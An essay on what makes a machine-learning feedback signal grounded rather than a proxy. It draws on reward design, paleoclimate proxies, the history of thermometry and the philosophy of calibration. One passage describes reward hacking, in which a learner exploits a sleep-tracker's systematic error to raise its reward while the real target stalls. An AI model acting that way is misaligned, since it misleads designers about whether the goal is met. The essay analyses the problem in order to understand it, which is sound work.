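# What makes a feedback signal count as grounded in the world rather than a proxy

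## What does it mean to call a training signal grounded, or a proxy?

In machine learning, a feedback signal is any quantity that a training procedure uses to correct a learning system, such as a temperature reading, a person's rating of an answer, or the result of running a program. Designers pick a signal because they want the system to get better at something, and the property of the world they want the signal to measure is its target. The signal is rarely the same as the target. For example, a company that trains a tutoring program wants pupils who can speak Spanish, but the training procedure uses their exam marks.

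Researchers call a training signal grounded if, roughly, the world itself supplies it, and a proxy if it stands in for something else. A signal can be both, because "grounded" describes where it comes from and "proxy" describes how it is used.

### How a reward trains a policy

Most of the signals discussed here are rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The system follows a policy, a learned rule for choosing its actions or answers, such as which way to turn a robot's wrist or which proof to write down. After it acts, it receives a reward, a single number, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward it can expect. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) express the quantity that training maximises as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first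 step, r₁ is the reward at the second, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. When a language model answers one question and stops, the sum has only one term, r₀.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used method, takes rewards as given and does not check them against the target. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward. The procedure subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. Suppose four answers to a mathematics problem earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the answers score +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the grader made a mistake and one of the answers that earned a 1 is wrong, it still scores +1, and training reinforces it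 as strongly as the correct one. Any connection between the reward and the target therefore has to be in place before this calculation begins.

Most of these numbers come from four kinds of source. Sensors measure physical quantities such as position, force or heart rate. People provide labels, for instance by rating an answer or picking the better of two, and engineers often train a second model to predict those labels so that they need fewer people. Verifiers are programs or models that automatically accept or reject an answer, for instance by comparing it with an answer key or running tests on it. Outcome data record what happened after an action, such as deaths, sales or whether a forecast came true.

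The source of a feedback signal matters because some sources cannot measure some targets. In *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, software can compute the distance between two objects from their recorded positions, but measuring cleanliness requires other evidence, such as a person's judgement or a classifier trained on examples of clean and dirty tables. The survey warns that any source of reward can omit a condition that matters or introduce errors that a learner can exploit, and it does not treat this difference as a reason to rank sensors above judgements.

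### Grounded rewards

Two reinforcement-learning researchers, Silver and Sutton, did much to popularize the word "grounded". Their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a preprint of a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*, argues that language models are limited because they typically learn from human prejudgement, in which an expert judges a system's proposal before anyone has seen what it leads to. A system trained this way has trouble discovering strategies that its raters undervalue. Silver and Sutton propose using grounded rewards instead, which they describe as "signals that arise from the environment itself".

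They count a wide range of signals as grounded. A health assistant could learn from a combination of the user's resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels, and a language tutor from exam results. An agent working against global warming could learn from measured carbon dioxide levels, and one looking for a stronger material from the tensile strength that a materials simulator returns. They add that the world has many such quantities, including profit, sales, hunger, energy consumption and likes.

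People can supply grounded rewards too. On this account, a user gives a grounded signal by reporting that a cake was tasty or how much a headache hurts. An expert who reads the recipe and calls it good does not give a grounded signal, even if the expert and the user are the same person using the same five-point scale, because the expert gives the rating before anyone has baked the cake.

The definition combines a test of where the signal comes from with a test of whether it follows the consequences of what the system did. In the cake example both tests give the same result, because Silver and Sutton count a person who lives with the consequences as part of the agent's environment. In other cases the results can differ. A materials simulator's output isn't a person's judgment of the agent's proposal, but the simulator returns a tensile strength before anyone has pulled on any material, and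 in that respect its number resembles the expert's opinion of the recipe. (The discussion of sensors covers how far a simulator can count as an instrument.) A Spanish exam comes after the teaching, but an examiner marks the essays, and an examining board decided beforehand what good Spanish is.

Verifiers are similarly hard to classify. Yang and colleagues point out that when a program compares a model's output with the correct answer, people still influence the result because someone supplied that answer. They note that even rewards they categorize as environment-grounded, such as the results of running code and the outcomes of games, may depend on references and rules that people made.

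The definition still fails if we read "environment" as reinforcement-learning researchers often do, to mean everything outside the agent that it interacts with. The simulator then passes, since its output is a consequence of the agent's action in that environment. But the expert also passes, since the expert is outside the agent and the verdict on the recipe is a consequence of the agent writing it. To exclude the expert, we have to say that the verdict is the wrong sort of consequence because what matters is how the cake turns out. That depends on what the signal is supposed to be a signal of, which is not part of either test.

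A like passes both tests, because it comes from a user after the post has appeared. But it may reflect enjoyment, agreement, friendship with the author, or habit. If the designers wanted informative posts, they can't tell whether they are getting them from where and when a like originated.

Carbon dioxide is a harder case because the instruments that measure it may be faultless. In *stable isotopes in unstable times*, the philosopher Joseph Wilson writes that worldwide carbon dioxide averages could in principle be used to measure a single country's emissions if the contribution of every other country could be tightly constrained, which would be difficult. An agent rewarded when the worldwide level falls presents the same problem. Its work is only one of many causes, so if a recession shuts factories, the reward goes up whatever the agent did.

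None of this refutes Silver and Sutton. They wanted to explain how a learner could get past the limits of its raters, and for that purpose it may be enough that the signal does not depend on what the raters already believe. They also anticipate that a fixed signal may turn out to be the wrong one, and they sketch a way to adjust it with users' feedback, though they concede that perfect alignment is not guaranteed. But "grounded" in their sense describes where a signal came from and when, so calling a signal grounded does not imply that it tracks the goal.

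### The same quantities under another name

Other researchers in the same field call this sort of quantity a proxy. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) describe a procedure that begins with what they call fundamental objectives, such as minimising a car passenger's discomfort. Such objectives typically can't be measured directly, so the designer substitutes measurable "outcome variables". Trip duration in seconds stands in for time, peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) for collisions, and a passenger-satisfaction score for discomfort.

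All of these arise in the environment, during or after the journey. The satisfaction score is practically the same as the cake report. It is grounded in Silver and Sutton's usage and a proxy in Shi and Knox's. The two usages don't contradict each other, because Shi and Knox are describing how the number relates to what the designer wants. That relation can be tight or loose. Trip duration is very nearly what "minimise time" means. Jerk is a much worse stand-in for collisions, because a car that avoids a crash by braking hard gets a bad score for doing the right thing.

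*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formally defines the contrast. The true reward function, r\*, expresses the designer's preferences by assigning each outcome a number between −1 and 1. It is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation, the proxy reward r̂, which could, for example, be a neural network fitted to people's choices. Both functions take the outcome itself as input, so they would still value some outcomes differently even if every measurement were perfect.

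A signal can go wrong in two ways. It can misstate the quantity it measures, or it can measure that quantity correctly when the designers wanted something else. A causal definition covers both cases by defining a proxy as a signal that can diverge from its target because other causes, called confounding factors, also affect it. This definition applies whether the source is a person, a program or a physical object.

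### One night's sleep

Sleep duration was one of the proposed rewards for a health assistant. Suppose it comes from a wristband that records movement and pulse, and that one morning the wristband shows 7 hours and 12 minutes.

Philosophers of measurement call those digits an indication, meaning the final state of an instrument before anyone interprets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* separates indications from measurement results, which are claims about the object, typically with a unit and an estimate of uncertainty. Its example is the claim that an object has a mass of 20±1 grams with a probability of 68%. For the wristband, the result might be that the user slept for 7.2 hours, plus or minus half an hour. The half hour is made up, but there has to be some margin of error.

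Getting from the digits to the claim requires a model of how the instrument, the object and their surroundings interact. The wristband's model presumably includes the assumption that people who lie still with a slow pulse are asleep. Changing the model changes the result, even when the indication stays the same. Someone who knows that this user reads in bed for forty minutes every night can infer from 7:12 that the user slept about six and a half hours. Choosing how to make this conversion is called calibration, and Watkins (2024), in *Paleoclimate Proxies and the Benefits of Disunity*, notes that the conversion sometimes happens inside the instrument. It is then easy to overlook, because the wristband displays hours and minutes of sleep even though it detects only movement and pulse.

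The target is separate from the measurement result. The designers wanted the user to be healthier, or at least rested. If the user lies awake reading and the band counts it as sleep, the measurement result is false. If the user has a fever and sleeps for eleven hours, the band can record this correctly. The measurement result is then true, but the reward is high even though the user is ill. The same wristband would have served the designers well if they had only wanted to know how long the user lay still. So whether 7:12 is a proxy, and how poor a one, depends on what it is for.

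Training on such a number creates a further problem, because it uses the indication and ignores the half-hour uncertainty. Suppose the procedure compares two pieces of advice, one followed by 7.1 hours of sleep and the other by 7.2. The average is 7.15 and the standard deviation 0.05, so by the method described above they score −1 and +1. Nights of 5 and 9 hours would also score −1 and +1, so a six-minute difference, which the band cannot resolve, pushes the policy as hard as a four-hour one.

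Random errors do limited harm, since they tend to cancel over many nights. A systematic error depends on some feature of the case and recurs whenever that feature does, so it does not cancel. For example, a band that mistakes quiet wakefulness for sleep will always score too highly the advice to lie motionless in the dark with an audiobook. The learner can exploit this error because it raises the learner's score and the learner's own behaviour can bring it about. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises the signal this way while the target stalls or falls.

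### Mercury and seashells

One possible answer is that the wristband is too indirect, and that a grounded signal measures its quantity directly. Climate scientists have long drawn a similar distinction, calling a mercury thermometer's reading a direct measurement of temperature and the chemistry of old seashells a proxy for it.

The shells are built from calcite by single-celled sea creatures called foraminifera. Calcite contains oxygen, and the colder the water, the more of the heavy isotope oxygen-18 goes into the shell. A laboratory can measure the proportion of oxygen-18 in a shell that sank to the sea floor long ago and work out how warm the water was.

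Boudinot and Wilson (2020), in *Does a proxy measure up?*, deny that directness separates measurements from proxies. A mercury thermometer and the isotopes in a shell both indicate temperature indirectly, through the height of a column of mercury in one case and a ratio of isotopes in the other. Temperature affects both, but so do other causes. Air pressure changes the height of the mercury, and the isotope ratio depends on the isotopes already in the surrounding water, the water's acidity, and the organism's biology.

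For Boudinot and Wilson, the difference lies in how people deal with those confounding factors. The maker of a mercury thermometer seals the mercury in glass so that changes in atmospheric pressure don't affect the reading. In an electrical thermometer, the resistance of the metal probe varies with its length, width and composition as well as with temperature, so the maker calibrates the instrument to remove the other influences. No one can do this to a shell that formed in the distant past. Researchers can only estimate how much some other cause contributed to the reading, and subtract it. Wilson calls this vicarious control, as opposed to physical control.

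The early history of the method shows what happens when a factor escapes both. In 1951 the chemist Samuel Epstein and colleagues published a calibration for the shells: temperature = 14.8 − 5.41 × δ¹⁸O, where δ¹⁸O is the amount of oxygen-18 relative to a standard, in parts per thousand. By this formula, a rise of one part per thousand counts as 5.41 degrees of cooling, whatever caused it. Cesare Emiliani applied the method to shells from deep-sea cores, and in 1955 concluded that equatorial oceans had warmed and cooled by as much as 6 °C over past glacial cycles. But polar ice contains disproportionately little oxygen-18, so the sea becomes richer in it when ice sheets grow and poorer when they melt. In 1967 Nicholas Shackleton argued that much of the warming Emiliani had found was actually melting ice, which lowers δ¹⁸O in the shells just as warming does. By Wilson's account, the model had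 left out the link between ice volume and the water's isotopes, and no mass spectrometer, however precise, could correct for that.

### A scale of proxies

Boudinot and Wilson replace the distinction between direct and indirect measurement with a scale of four positions. At one end is the controlled measurement, in which the instrument's makers have designed away the effects of all *known* confounding factors. Their standard example is the sealed thermometer. If someone discovered a new factor, the thermometer would lose its place until its makers found a way to remove that factor's effects too, so even the best position on the scale depends partly on what people have thought to check.

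The next type is the observation-constrained proxy, in which the calibration formula includes the confounding factor and a separate measurement supplies its value. A shell record qualifies when researchers have independent evidence about the water in which the shell grew. One source of such evidence is the ratio of magnesium to calcium in foraminifera, which also varies with temperature, but for different reasons, and so provides a second temperature estimate. Researchers can put that estimate into the oxygen formula and solve for the composition of the water.

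For an inference-constrained proxy, the formula still includes the confounding factor, but no one can measure it, so researchers have to infer its value from similar cases. This is usually the case for seas of 100 million years ago. Some researchers start with an average isotopic value for sea water in a world without ice sheets, then adjust it for latitude using the pattern in today's oceans. They assume that all ice-free oceans were isotopically alike and that the modern latitude pattern held then. Those assumptions may be quite reasonable, but there is no obvious way to put an error bar on them, so the true uncertainty is larger than any the laboratory can report.

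The correlation-constrained proxy, at the far end, has a statistical relationship to its target but no adequate account of what else affects it. Boudinot and Wilson's main example is TEX86, an index of the number of rings in certain fatty molecules from marine microbes. In 2002 researchers found that the index in modern sediments rose and fell with the temperature of the sea surface above, and they proposed using it to estimate past temperatures. But the microbes that seemed to make most of the molecules live well below the surface. Different regions needed different formulas, which is odd if the index simply follows temperature. Laboratory cultures showed that the rings also respond to nutrients, growth phase and demands on the cell's energy. Studies still reported temperatures in degrees. Boudinot and Wilson warn that with a proxy of this kind, confounding factors might produce the entire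 signal and researchers would still read it as temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about psychological questionnaires, that a good fit between the responses and a statistical model does not yet determine what the questionnaire measures.

The wristband could fall almost anywhere on this scale. If its maker only fitted movement and pulse to a sample of nights in a sleep laboratory, it is correlation-constrained. If the maker also subtracts the time other people typically take to fall asleep, it is inference-constrained for that one factor. Adding a headband that detects when this user falls asleep would make it observation-constrained. These classifications assume that the target is hours of sleep. If the target is health, the wristband ranks lower, because none of these corrections accounts for fevers.

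In the later essay, Wilson argues that reliability depends on how well someone has controlled the confounding factors, whichever method they used. After decades of corrections, for example, the oxygen record has become one of the most reliable proxies in the study of past climates. The 2020 paper encourages reading the scale as a ranking of trustworthiness to some extent, since it holds that proxies should ideally develop into controlled measurements. The later view seems better, because a thermometer reading with uncontrolled confounders is less reliable than a well-corrected shell record. For training signals, this suggests that whether the signal comes from a sensor or a person matters less than which other causes move the number and what anyone has done about each of them.

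The comparison with climate science is limited because Epstein's formula had no effect on the foraminifera or the ice sheets. Training, however, selects whatever behaviour raises the signal, and some of that behaviour may itself be a confounding factor that was absent when the designers calibrated it. A signal could therefore be well controlled when training starts and badly controlled a month later, even if the instrument hasn't changed.

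### What grounding could be

Three answers are worth testing. The first is Silver and Sutton's, that grounding may depend on a signal's origin. If so, the cake-eater's report should hold up better in training than the expert's verdict, and the reason should be where and when the report originates. We would still need to decide whether simulators and answer keys count as grounded.

Or grounding may be a matter of how far someone has controlled the signal's other causes. It then comes in degrees and is always relative to a target. A carefully designed human label could be better grounded than a carelessly taken sensor reading. Boudinot and Wilson do not discuss rewards, but this view is the natural extension of their scale.

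The remaining possibility is that no signal is grounded. Every signal is an effect with several causes, and the known confounding factors are only those that someone has found so far. Corrections don't obviously help, because each one relies on another measurement with confounding factors of its own. The shells show how such a regress might run. Magnesium helps to correct the oxygen record, and Watkins explains that paleoclimatologists calibrate their proxies against thermometer records, but the people who made the first thermometers had no such records to compare them with.

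## How can a measurement be trusted when nothing else gives access to the quantity?

A thermometer maker can mark a glass tube where the liquid stands in melting ice and again where it stands in boiling water, then divide the gap into a hundred equal parts. Two tubes with different liquids will agree at 0 and 100 because the maker set those points, but they need not agree in between. In a bath where mercury stands at 50, alcohol stands at 44 and water at 26. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 history of thermometry, reproduces these figures from the book. To find out which liquid is right, the maker would have to know the bath's temperature, which itself requires a thermometer.

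Philosophers call this the coordination problem, and it isn't peculiar to heat. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, states it for mass. Physicists test a theory of mass by measuring masses, but to know whether their measurements are reliable they already need some theory of how mass relates to force and motion. Chang's version is more exact. Someone wants to measure a quantity X that no one can observe directly, so they observe something else, Y, and infer X from a law, X = f(Y). To test the law they would have to compare values of Y with values of X, and the only values of X they have are the ones they got from the law. For the glass tube, Y is the height h of the liquid, and dividing the tube evenly amounts to adopting the law

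temperature = 100 × (h − h₀) / (h₁₀₀ − h₀),

where h₀ and h₁₀₀ are the heights at the two marks. This is a straight line. If it holds for mercury it can't also hold for alcohol, whose column has risen only 44% of the way when the mercury has risen half.

### Choosing by convention

The physicist Ernst Mach concluded in 1896 that there is no fact about which liquid expands most evenly with temperature. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, "equal steps of temperature" has no definite meaning until people have chosen a standard liquid. Hans Reichenbach argued along similar lines about length. Suppose a surveyor measures a table with a rod in one city, then carries the rod to another. The surveyor can compare it with other rods to check that it kept its length, but no experiment could detect a force that stretched every object in the same proportion. Reichenbach therefore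 treated the statement that a rod keeps its length when moved as a rule for applying the concept of equal length, not as a claim that could be true or false.

This position, conventionalism, stops the regress, and part of it is undisputed, since the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is a matter of agreement. Operationalists went further and let each measuring procedure define its own quantity. But Mach's argument only shows that logic doesn't settle which liquid to use. Evidence could still favor one over another. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C and then expands, so a water column can stand at the same height in a bath near freezing and in a noticeably warmer one, which is a good reason not to use water. Tal objects that conventionalists dismissed choices like this as mere convenience and overlooked the experiments behind them. They also pictured a change of standard as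 a sudden, arbitrary switch in usage, but most real standards have changed gradually, with each new one designed to fit its predecessor and reduce uncertainty.

### From skin to thermometer

In Chang's history, people first measured heat by touch. They noticed that fluids seemed to expand when things felt hotter, and built thermoscopes, which show a fluid rising and falling but have no numerical scale. The readings then conflicted with the sensations that had made them credible. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) mentions caves, which feel warmer in winter but are warmer in summer. People trusted the thermoscope over touch because its readings were more consistent across places and observers, though they had no independent proof that it tracked heat better.

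A numerical temperature scale needs fixed points, but the points first used turned out to vary. According to the NYU notes, Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac recorded water boiling at 101.232 °C in 1812, and in 1842 François Marcet heated ordinary water past 105 °C in glass vessels that had previously held sulphuric acid. Investigators had to decide what counted as boiling, where to put the thermometer and what sort of vessel to use before they could get a steady reading.

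In 1772 De Luc tried to identify the best liquid for thermometers by calculation. He reasoned that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should mix to a temperature exactly halfway between the two. His scale ran from 0 at freezing to 80 at boiling, so the mixture should have been at 40. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2. De Luc declared that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumes that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton argued from one theory of heat that such mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy argued from another that they were colder. It is hard to see how anyone could have decided between them without a thermometer they already trusted.

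### Regnault's test

Henri Victor Regnault, whose results date from 1847, set a much weaker requirement, which he called comparability. All thermometers of the same type must give the same reading in the same circumstances. Whatever the true temperature is, a type of thermometer that gives it must at least meet this requirement, and anyone can test for it without a theory of heat.

Mercury thermometers failed because those made of different glass disagreed with each other. When an air thermometer read 250 °C, mercury thermometers made of four kinds of glass read between 250.05 and 253.00 °C. When it read 350 °C, one made of ordinary glass read 354.00 °C and one made of crystal read 360.50 °C. Air thermometers, which give the temperature from the pressure of trapped air, agreed much more closely. Regnault filled two with air at different densities and compared them up to about 340 °C, and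 their readings never differed by more than 0.29 degrees.

To correct for the air in some thin tubes, Regnault needed its temperature, which he measured with a mercury thermometer, the very instrument he was discrediting. Chang defends him on the grounds that the tubes held little air, that mercury and air thermometers agree well at moderate temperatures, and that the experiment tested whether the final readings matched, however Regnault had arrived at them.

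Comparability rests on the assumption that a real physical property can't have two different values in the same situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value, and neither logic nor experience can prove it. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) describes comparability as a minimum condition for treating something as measurable, and adds that Regnault had not proved the air thermometer correct. Instruments can easily pass the comparability test for the wrong reasons. For example, thermometers that are all stuck at 20 agree perfectly. The test also can't show which type of thermometer is correct if several types pass but differ from one another, or if none passes. Regnault had some reason to worry about this, because a thermometer filled with another gas read almost 3 degrees below the air thermometer at 320 °C.

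In 1837 Claude Pouillet compared instruments that depend on different physical effects, a test that a stuck thermometer would fail. He used a thermocouple, in which heating the junction of two metals produces an electric current, and had checked it against an air thermometer. The thermocouple put the freezing point of mercury at −40.5 °C, and six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. Chang, quoted in the NYU notes, describes the result as a "consistent ring of measurement methods".

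Chang calls this kind of history epistemic iteration. People build each stage of knowledge on the previous one to better meet an epistemic aim, such as precision or consistency, and the new stage may correct the old one. People relied on touch to justify trusting thermoscopes, then used thermoscopes to correct judgments made by touch. Regnault used mercury thermometers to help operate the air thermometer that revealed their faults. The coordination problem is still circular, but Chang and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argue that the circularity is harmless and looks like a failure only to someone who insists on starting without presuppositions. For Chang, a later thermometer is better by standards its makers already held, but Isaac quotes him as saying that "Truth, in the sense of correspondence to reality, is beyond our reach."

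### Van Fraassen's two demands

Van Fraassen turned the lesson into a requirement on scientific theories, which he calls empirical grounding. The requirement has two parts, which *Let's Take the Metaphysical Bull by the Horns* borrows from the mathematician Hermann Weyl. First, it must in principle be possible to determine the value of any quantity in the theory, in a particular case, from observations. Second, all the ways the theory provides of determining that value must give the same result, a condition Weyl called concordance.

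His everyday example is the air intake of a car. The engine's electronics need a measurement of how much air is flowing in. One kind of sensor uses a hot wire and detects differences in temperature, while another has a small vane that the air turns. Engineers can tell that both measure the same quantity only because they have a model of the gas, whose equations connect temperature and rotation with flow. With the model, they can check whether the two sensors agree even if the readings are imprecise, since two ranges can be consistent or inconsistent just as two numbers can.

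Concordance can fail even when none of the instruments is faulty. Classical physicists assumed that every good clock would measure the same duration for a rocket's flight. But if the speed of light is the same for everyone, clocks in relative motion give different answers, and van Fraassen concludes that duration as the classical physicists conceived it doesn't exist. Even when a theory describes a quantity clearly and people build excellent instruments for it, there may be no single thing that all the instruments measure.

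### The isolation objection

Van Fraassen and Chang are coherentists about measurement, which means they hold that a measurement can be trusted because it fits with theory and with other measurements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the standard objection to such views, the isolation objection. Coherence is a relation among the parts of a system, and even a detailed work of fiction can have it, so it is unclear why coherence should tell us anything about what lies outside the system.

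Dalton's law, which says that elements combine in whole-number proportions, at first conflicted with some of the best measurements available. Thomas Kuhn pointed out that chemists managed to correct and improve their techniques only by assuming the law. If scientists adjust their measurements until they fit the theory, it's fair to ask whether a false theory could also have been made to fit.

Isaac offers a realist answer. He accepts everything the coherentists say about how measurement develops but denies that it cuts us off from the world. His main case is Avogadro's constant, N, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. Jean Perrin obtained it from Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny grains in a fluid, using Einstein's theory. Robert Millikan measured the charge on a single electron, e, by watching charged oil drops. The charge on a mole of electrons, F, was already known, so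 N could be calculated as F/e. With modern values, that is 96,485 coulombs divided by 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, or about 6.02 × 10²³. Brownian motion, which was Perrin's evidence, was at most a source of noise in Millikan's experiment. Other physicists got similar values of N from the radiation of hot bodies and from the blue of the sky.

Isaac doesn't treat this as an argument that atoms exist, because all the methods assumed that they do. But none of them assumed a value for N. He also thinks numbers are harder to adjust to fit than categories. Astronomers can redefine "planet" to exclude Pluto, but nobody can redefine the distance between 6.0 and 6.4 to make two results agree. Early methods gave two or three significant figures and often matched each other only to the nearest power of ten. By 2014 physicists had measured N to at least nine figures. He concludes that successful measurements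 reveal fixed points, which are stable features of the world whose distances from one another stay the same when theories change. For example, even if physicists revised their whole account of temperature, the freezing point of oxygen would keep its position relative to the boiling point of water.

This seems to me a good answer to the isolation objection, but Isaac claims too much for it. He says that convergence supports fixed points without any inference to the best explanation. Yet Einstein's treatment of Brownian motion and Millikan's treatment of oil drops both use Stokes's law for the drag on a small sphere, so a mistake in that law would have affected both results. The radiation method doesn't involve drag, so it counts for more here than another experiment with drops would. Ruling out shared mistakes in this way looks very much like ordinary inference to the best explanation. Also,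 knowing that a value is stable isn't enough to know which property it is the value of.

Coherentists have their own answer. In *Pragmatic Realism* (2016), Chang agrees that mere consistency among statements would cut knowledge off from reality. By coherence he means that people's actions fit together in a way that lets them achieve an aim, such as riding a bicycle or running the global positioning system. Neither wishful thinking nor agreement among friends will produce it. He takes literally Otto Neurath's comparison of scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea. Even without a dry dock, the sailors can tell whether the ship leaks. Chemists who relied on the claim that carbon forms four bonds could replace the hydrogen in methane with chlorine exactly four times. In *Realism for Realistic People* (2022), Chang accordingly calls a proposition true to the extent that people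 can carry out coherent activities by relying on it.

Put this way, Chang and Isaac are fairly close. Both think that experimenters don't control the results of their actions, and that the world affects the system through those results. They disagree about whether success entitles us to describe the world apart from our practices. Chang's version has a weakness, because success is relative to an aim, and people can succeed at a poor one. Dewulf (2026), in *Chang’s Hermeneutic Operational Coherence*, also argues that Chang's central notion, the coherence of an action, is ambiguous.

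### The shape of the Earth

Scientists let measurements overrule theories even though measurement itself depends heavily on theory. The metrologists Luca Mari, Paolo Carbone and Dario Petri and the philosopher Alessandro Giordani trace this authority to the theory that measurement relies on. In their account, which Ohnesorge (2023) describes in *The Epistemic Privilege of Measurement*, a measurement combines a general model of the property, a model of how a particular object has it, and a model of how that object affects the instrument. The general model allows scientists to define a unit that means the same to everyone, which makes the result subject-independent. The other two models tie the result to the particular object being measured, which makes it object-oriented. An expert's guess about an object's weight may be neither subject-independent nor object-oriented.

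Ohnesorge objects that people have measured things without any agreed general model. His example is the Earth's ellipticity, (a − b)/a, where a is the equatorial radius and b the polar radius. Newton treated the Earth as a rotating fluid whose particles all attract one another, and arrived at 3/692, later 1/230, which puts the poles about 28 kilometres nearer the centre than the equator is. Christiaan Huygens thought mutual attraction absurd. He assumed a force directed at the planet's centre and got 1/578, or about 11 kilometres. Giovanni Domenico Cassini and his son Jacques distrusted all theories of gravity and surveyed the ground. They compared two neighbouring stretches of a meridian in France and found the northern one shorter, at 56,960 toises (an old French unit of length) against 57,057. It should have been longer if the Earth were flattened at the poles. They got an ellipticity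 of −1/95, which means the Earth is stretched at the poles.

Each side had evidence. A pendulum clock that kept good time in Paris lost two and a half minutes a day in Cayenne, near the equator. This suggested that gravity was weaker there, and Newton cited it in his favour. Huygens had two pendulum clocks aboard a ship returning from the Cape of Good Hope, corrected their readings using his own theory, and found longitudes good to within five or six nautical miles. He suspected that earlier observers had let their pendulums swing too widely. Newton corrected the Cayenne result for the pendulum's expansion in the heat, and it then matched his prediction exactly. John Desaguliers, who sided with Newton, attacked the French survey. Neighbouring arcs differ little in length on any theory, and he calculated that errors in allowing for the height of the ground could exceed the 97 toises in question.

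Ohnesorge infers that the authority of measurement came from two commitments the disputants shared. They expected the same result under the same conditions, and they expected any variation to follow a law or to have an outside cause that someone could find. They therefore treated any discrepancy as an error that somebody had to explain. This is a persuasive account of how the inquiry stayed coherent, but it's a weaker reason to believe any particular number, and Ohnesorge doesn't offer it as one. The modern value is about 1/298, so all of them were wrong, and they could infer from the commitments that somebody was mistaken but not who. Some of their explanations were also better than others. Newton's correction happened to give the answer he wanted, whereas an opponent could check Desaguliers's criticism, because estimating an error in the height of a hill doesn't require a theory of gravity.

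### What a feedback signal would need

Conventionalists would let the designers of a training signal choose its scale. Their choice of zero and unit is harmless under Group Relative Policy Optimization, which scores each reward only relative to its group, so switching a reward from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes nothing. Switching the liquid in the thermometer can change the scores, because it alters the relative spacing of the readings. Suppose a system earns reward for heating and produces three baths that a mercury thermometer reads as 0, 50 and 100. The middle bath scores 0. A water thermometer reads the same baths as 0, 26 and 100, and the middle one scores −0.38, so training makes the behaviour that produced it less likely. Anyone who records a rater's stars as 3, 4 and 5 makes a similar choice, perhaps without noticing, by treating the steps between ratings as equal.

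Isaac would say that the stars aren't measurements yet. He reserves the word for procedures that put things on a scale with meaningful distances, which excludes bare rankings and verdicts of "better" or "worse". To meet his standard, a signal would have to give the same values as procedures that rest on different assumptions, and the agreement would have to get closer as people refined them. Two sleep-tracking wristbands of the same model that agreed on one wrist would satisfy Regnault, even if both counted quiet reading as sleep. Van Fraassen would want a theory of sleep that specifies other ways to measure it, such as electrodes on the scalp, and would want those results to agree with the band's. With a target like "helpfulness", we first have to ask whether there is one quantity at all. If well-made ways of determining it keep giving different answers, there may be no single quantity to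 measure, as with the clocks on the rocket.

Mari and colleagues' standard is hard to apply to training for a different reason. Suppose the band is sensitive to this sleeper and its hours mean the same to everybody. Before updating the policy, the training procedure reduces each night's hours to a comparison with the other nights in its group, which discards the unit that made the result subject-independent.

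Chang and Ohnesorge place more demands on the people doing the measuring than on the instrument. Designers can start with a crude signal and no agreed theory of the target, as long as they treat conflicts with other evidence as errors, look for the cause, and revise the signal when they find it. A reward that nobody is allowed to correct during training fails this condition, even if it was good at the start. Chang also emphasizes aims, which matter here because a team whose aim is to raise the score can fully achieve it without helping users sleep better.

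Tal doubts that this gradual correction will work for questionnaires about well-being as it did for temperature. What ought to count as well-being is partly an ethical question, and the answer varies with context. People lost nothing by trusting the thermoscope over their own sense of whether a cave was warm, but they have much less reason to trust a consistent questionnaire over their own judgement of whether someone's life is going well.

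## What does a calibration chain establish, and where does it end?

Most people who use a thermometer trust it without repeating Regnault's experiments, because the manufacturer compared it with a better thermometer, which a calibration laboratory had compared with a better one still. Metrologists, who specialise in units and standards, call such a series of comparisons a traceability chain. A reading from a sensor with a good traceability chain seems a strong candidate for a grounded training signal.

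### A process and a model of it

A nurse can put a thermometer under a patient's tongue or point an infrared one at the forehead. Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, asks how we can establish that both measure internal body temperature when they work differently. The infrared thermometer detects radiation from the skin, which is cooler than the inside of the body, so its maker has to build in a correction. Suppose the skin is at 34.0 °C. If the patient has been sitting in a warm room, the right correction might be 2.9 degrees, which gives a healthy 36.9 °C. If the patient has just come in from the cold, it might be 4.4 degrees, which gives 38.4 °C, a fever.

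I made up those corrections, but as with the wristband, the same indication gives different results under different models. This is central to the model-based account of measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this account, a measurement involves a physical process and a model of that process, including the people who operate the equipment. A more precise detector wouldn't help the nurse choose between the two temperatures, because the nurse needs to know where the patient has been and what cold air does to skin.

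The model has to fit the background theory of the quantity, or there is no reason to think that the thermometer measures internal temperature. The results also have to agree across different instruments, surroundings and models. If the corrected forehead readings match the oral ones both in the ward and beside an open door in January, it is reasonable to attribute the temperature to the patient and not to the device.

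### Calibration as modelling

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines calibration as a two-step operation. First, under specified conditions, someone establishes how the values of measurement standards relate to the instrument's indications, including the uncertainties in both. Then they use this information to establish how to obtain a measurement result from an indication.

For example, a common type of platinum probe has an electrical resistance of 100 ohms at 0 °C and gains about 0.385 ohms per degree near room temperature. In the first step, a technician puts the probe in baths of known temperature T, records the resistance R, and finds that

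R = 100 + 0.385 × T.

The second step turns the formula round:

T = (R − 100) / 0.385.

A resistance of 107.7 ohms therefore means 20 °C.

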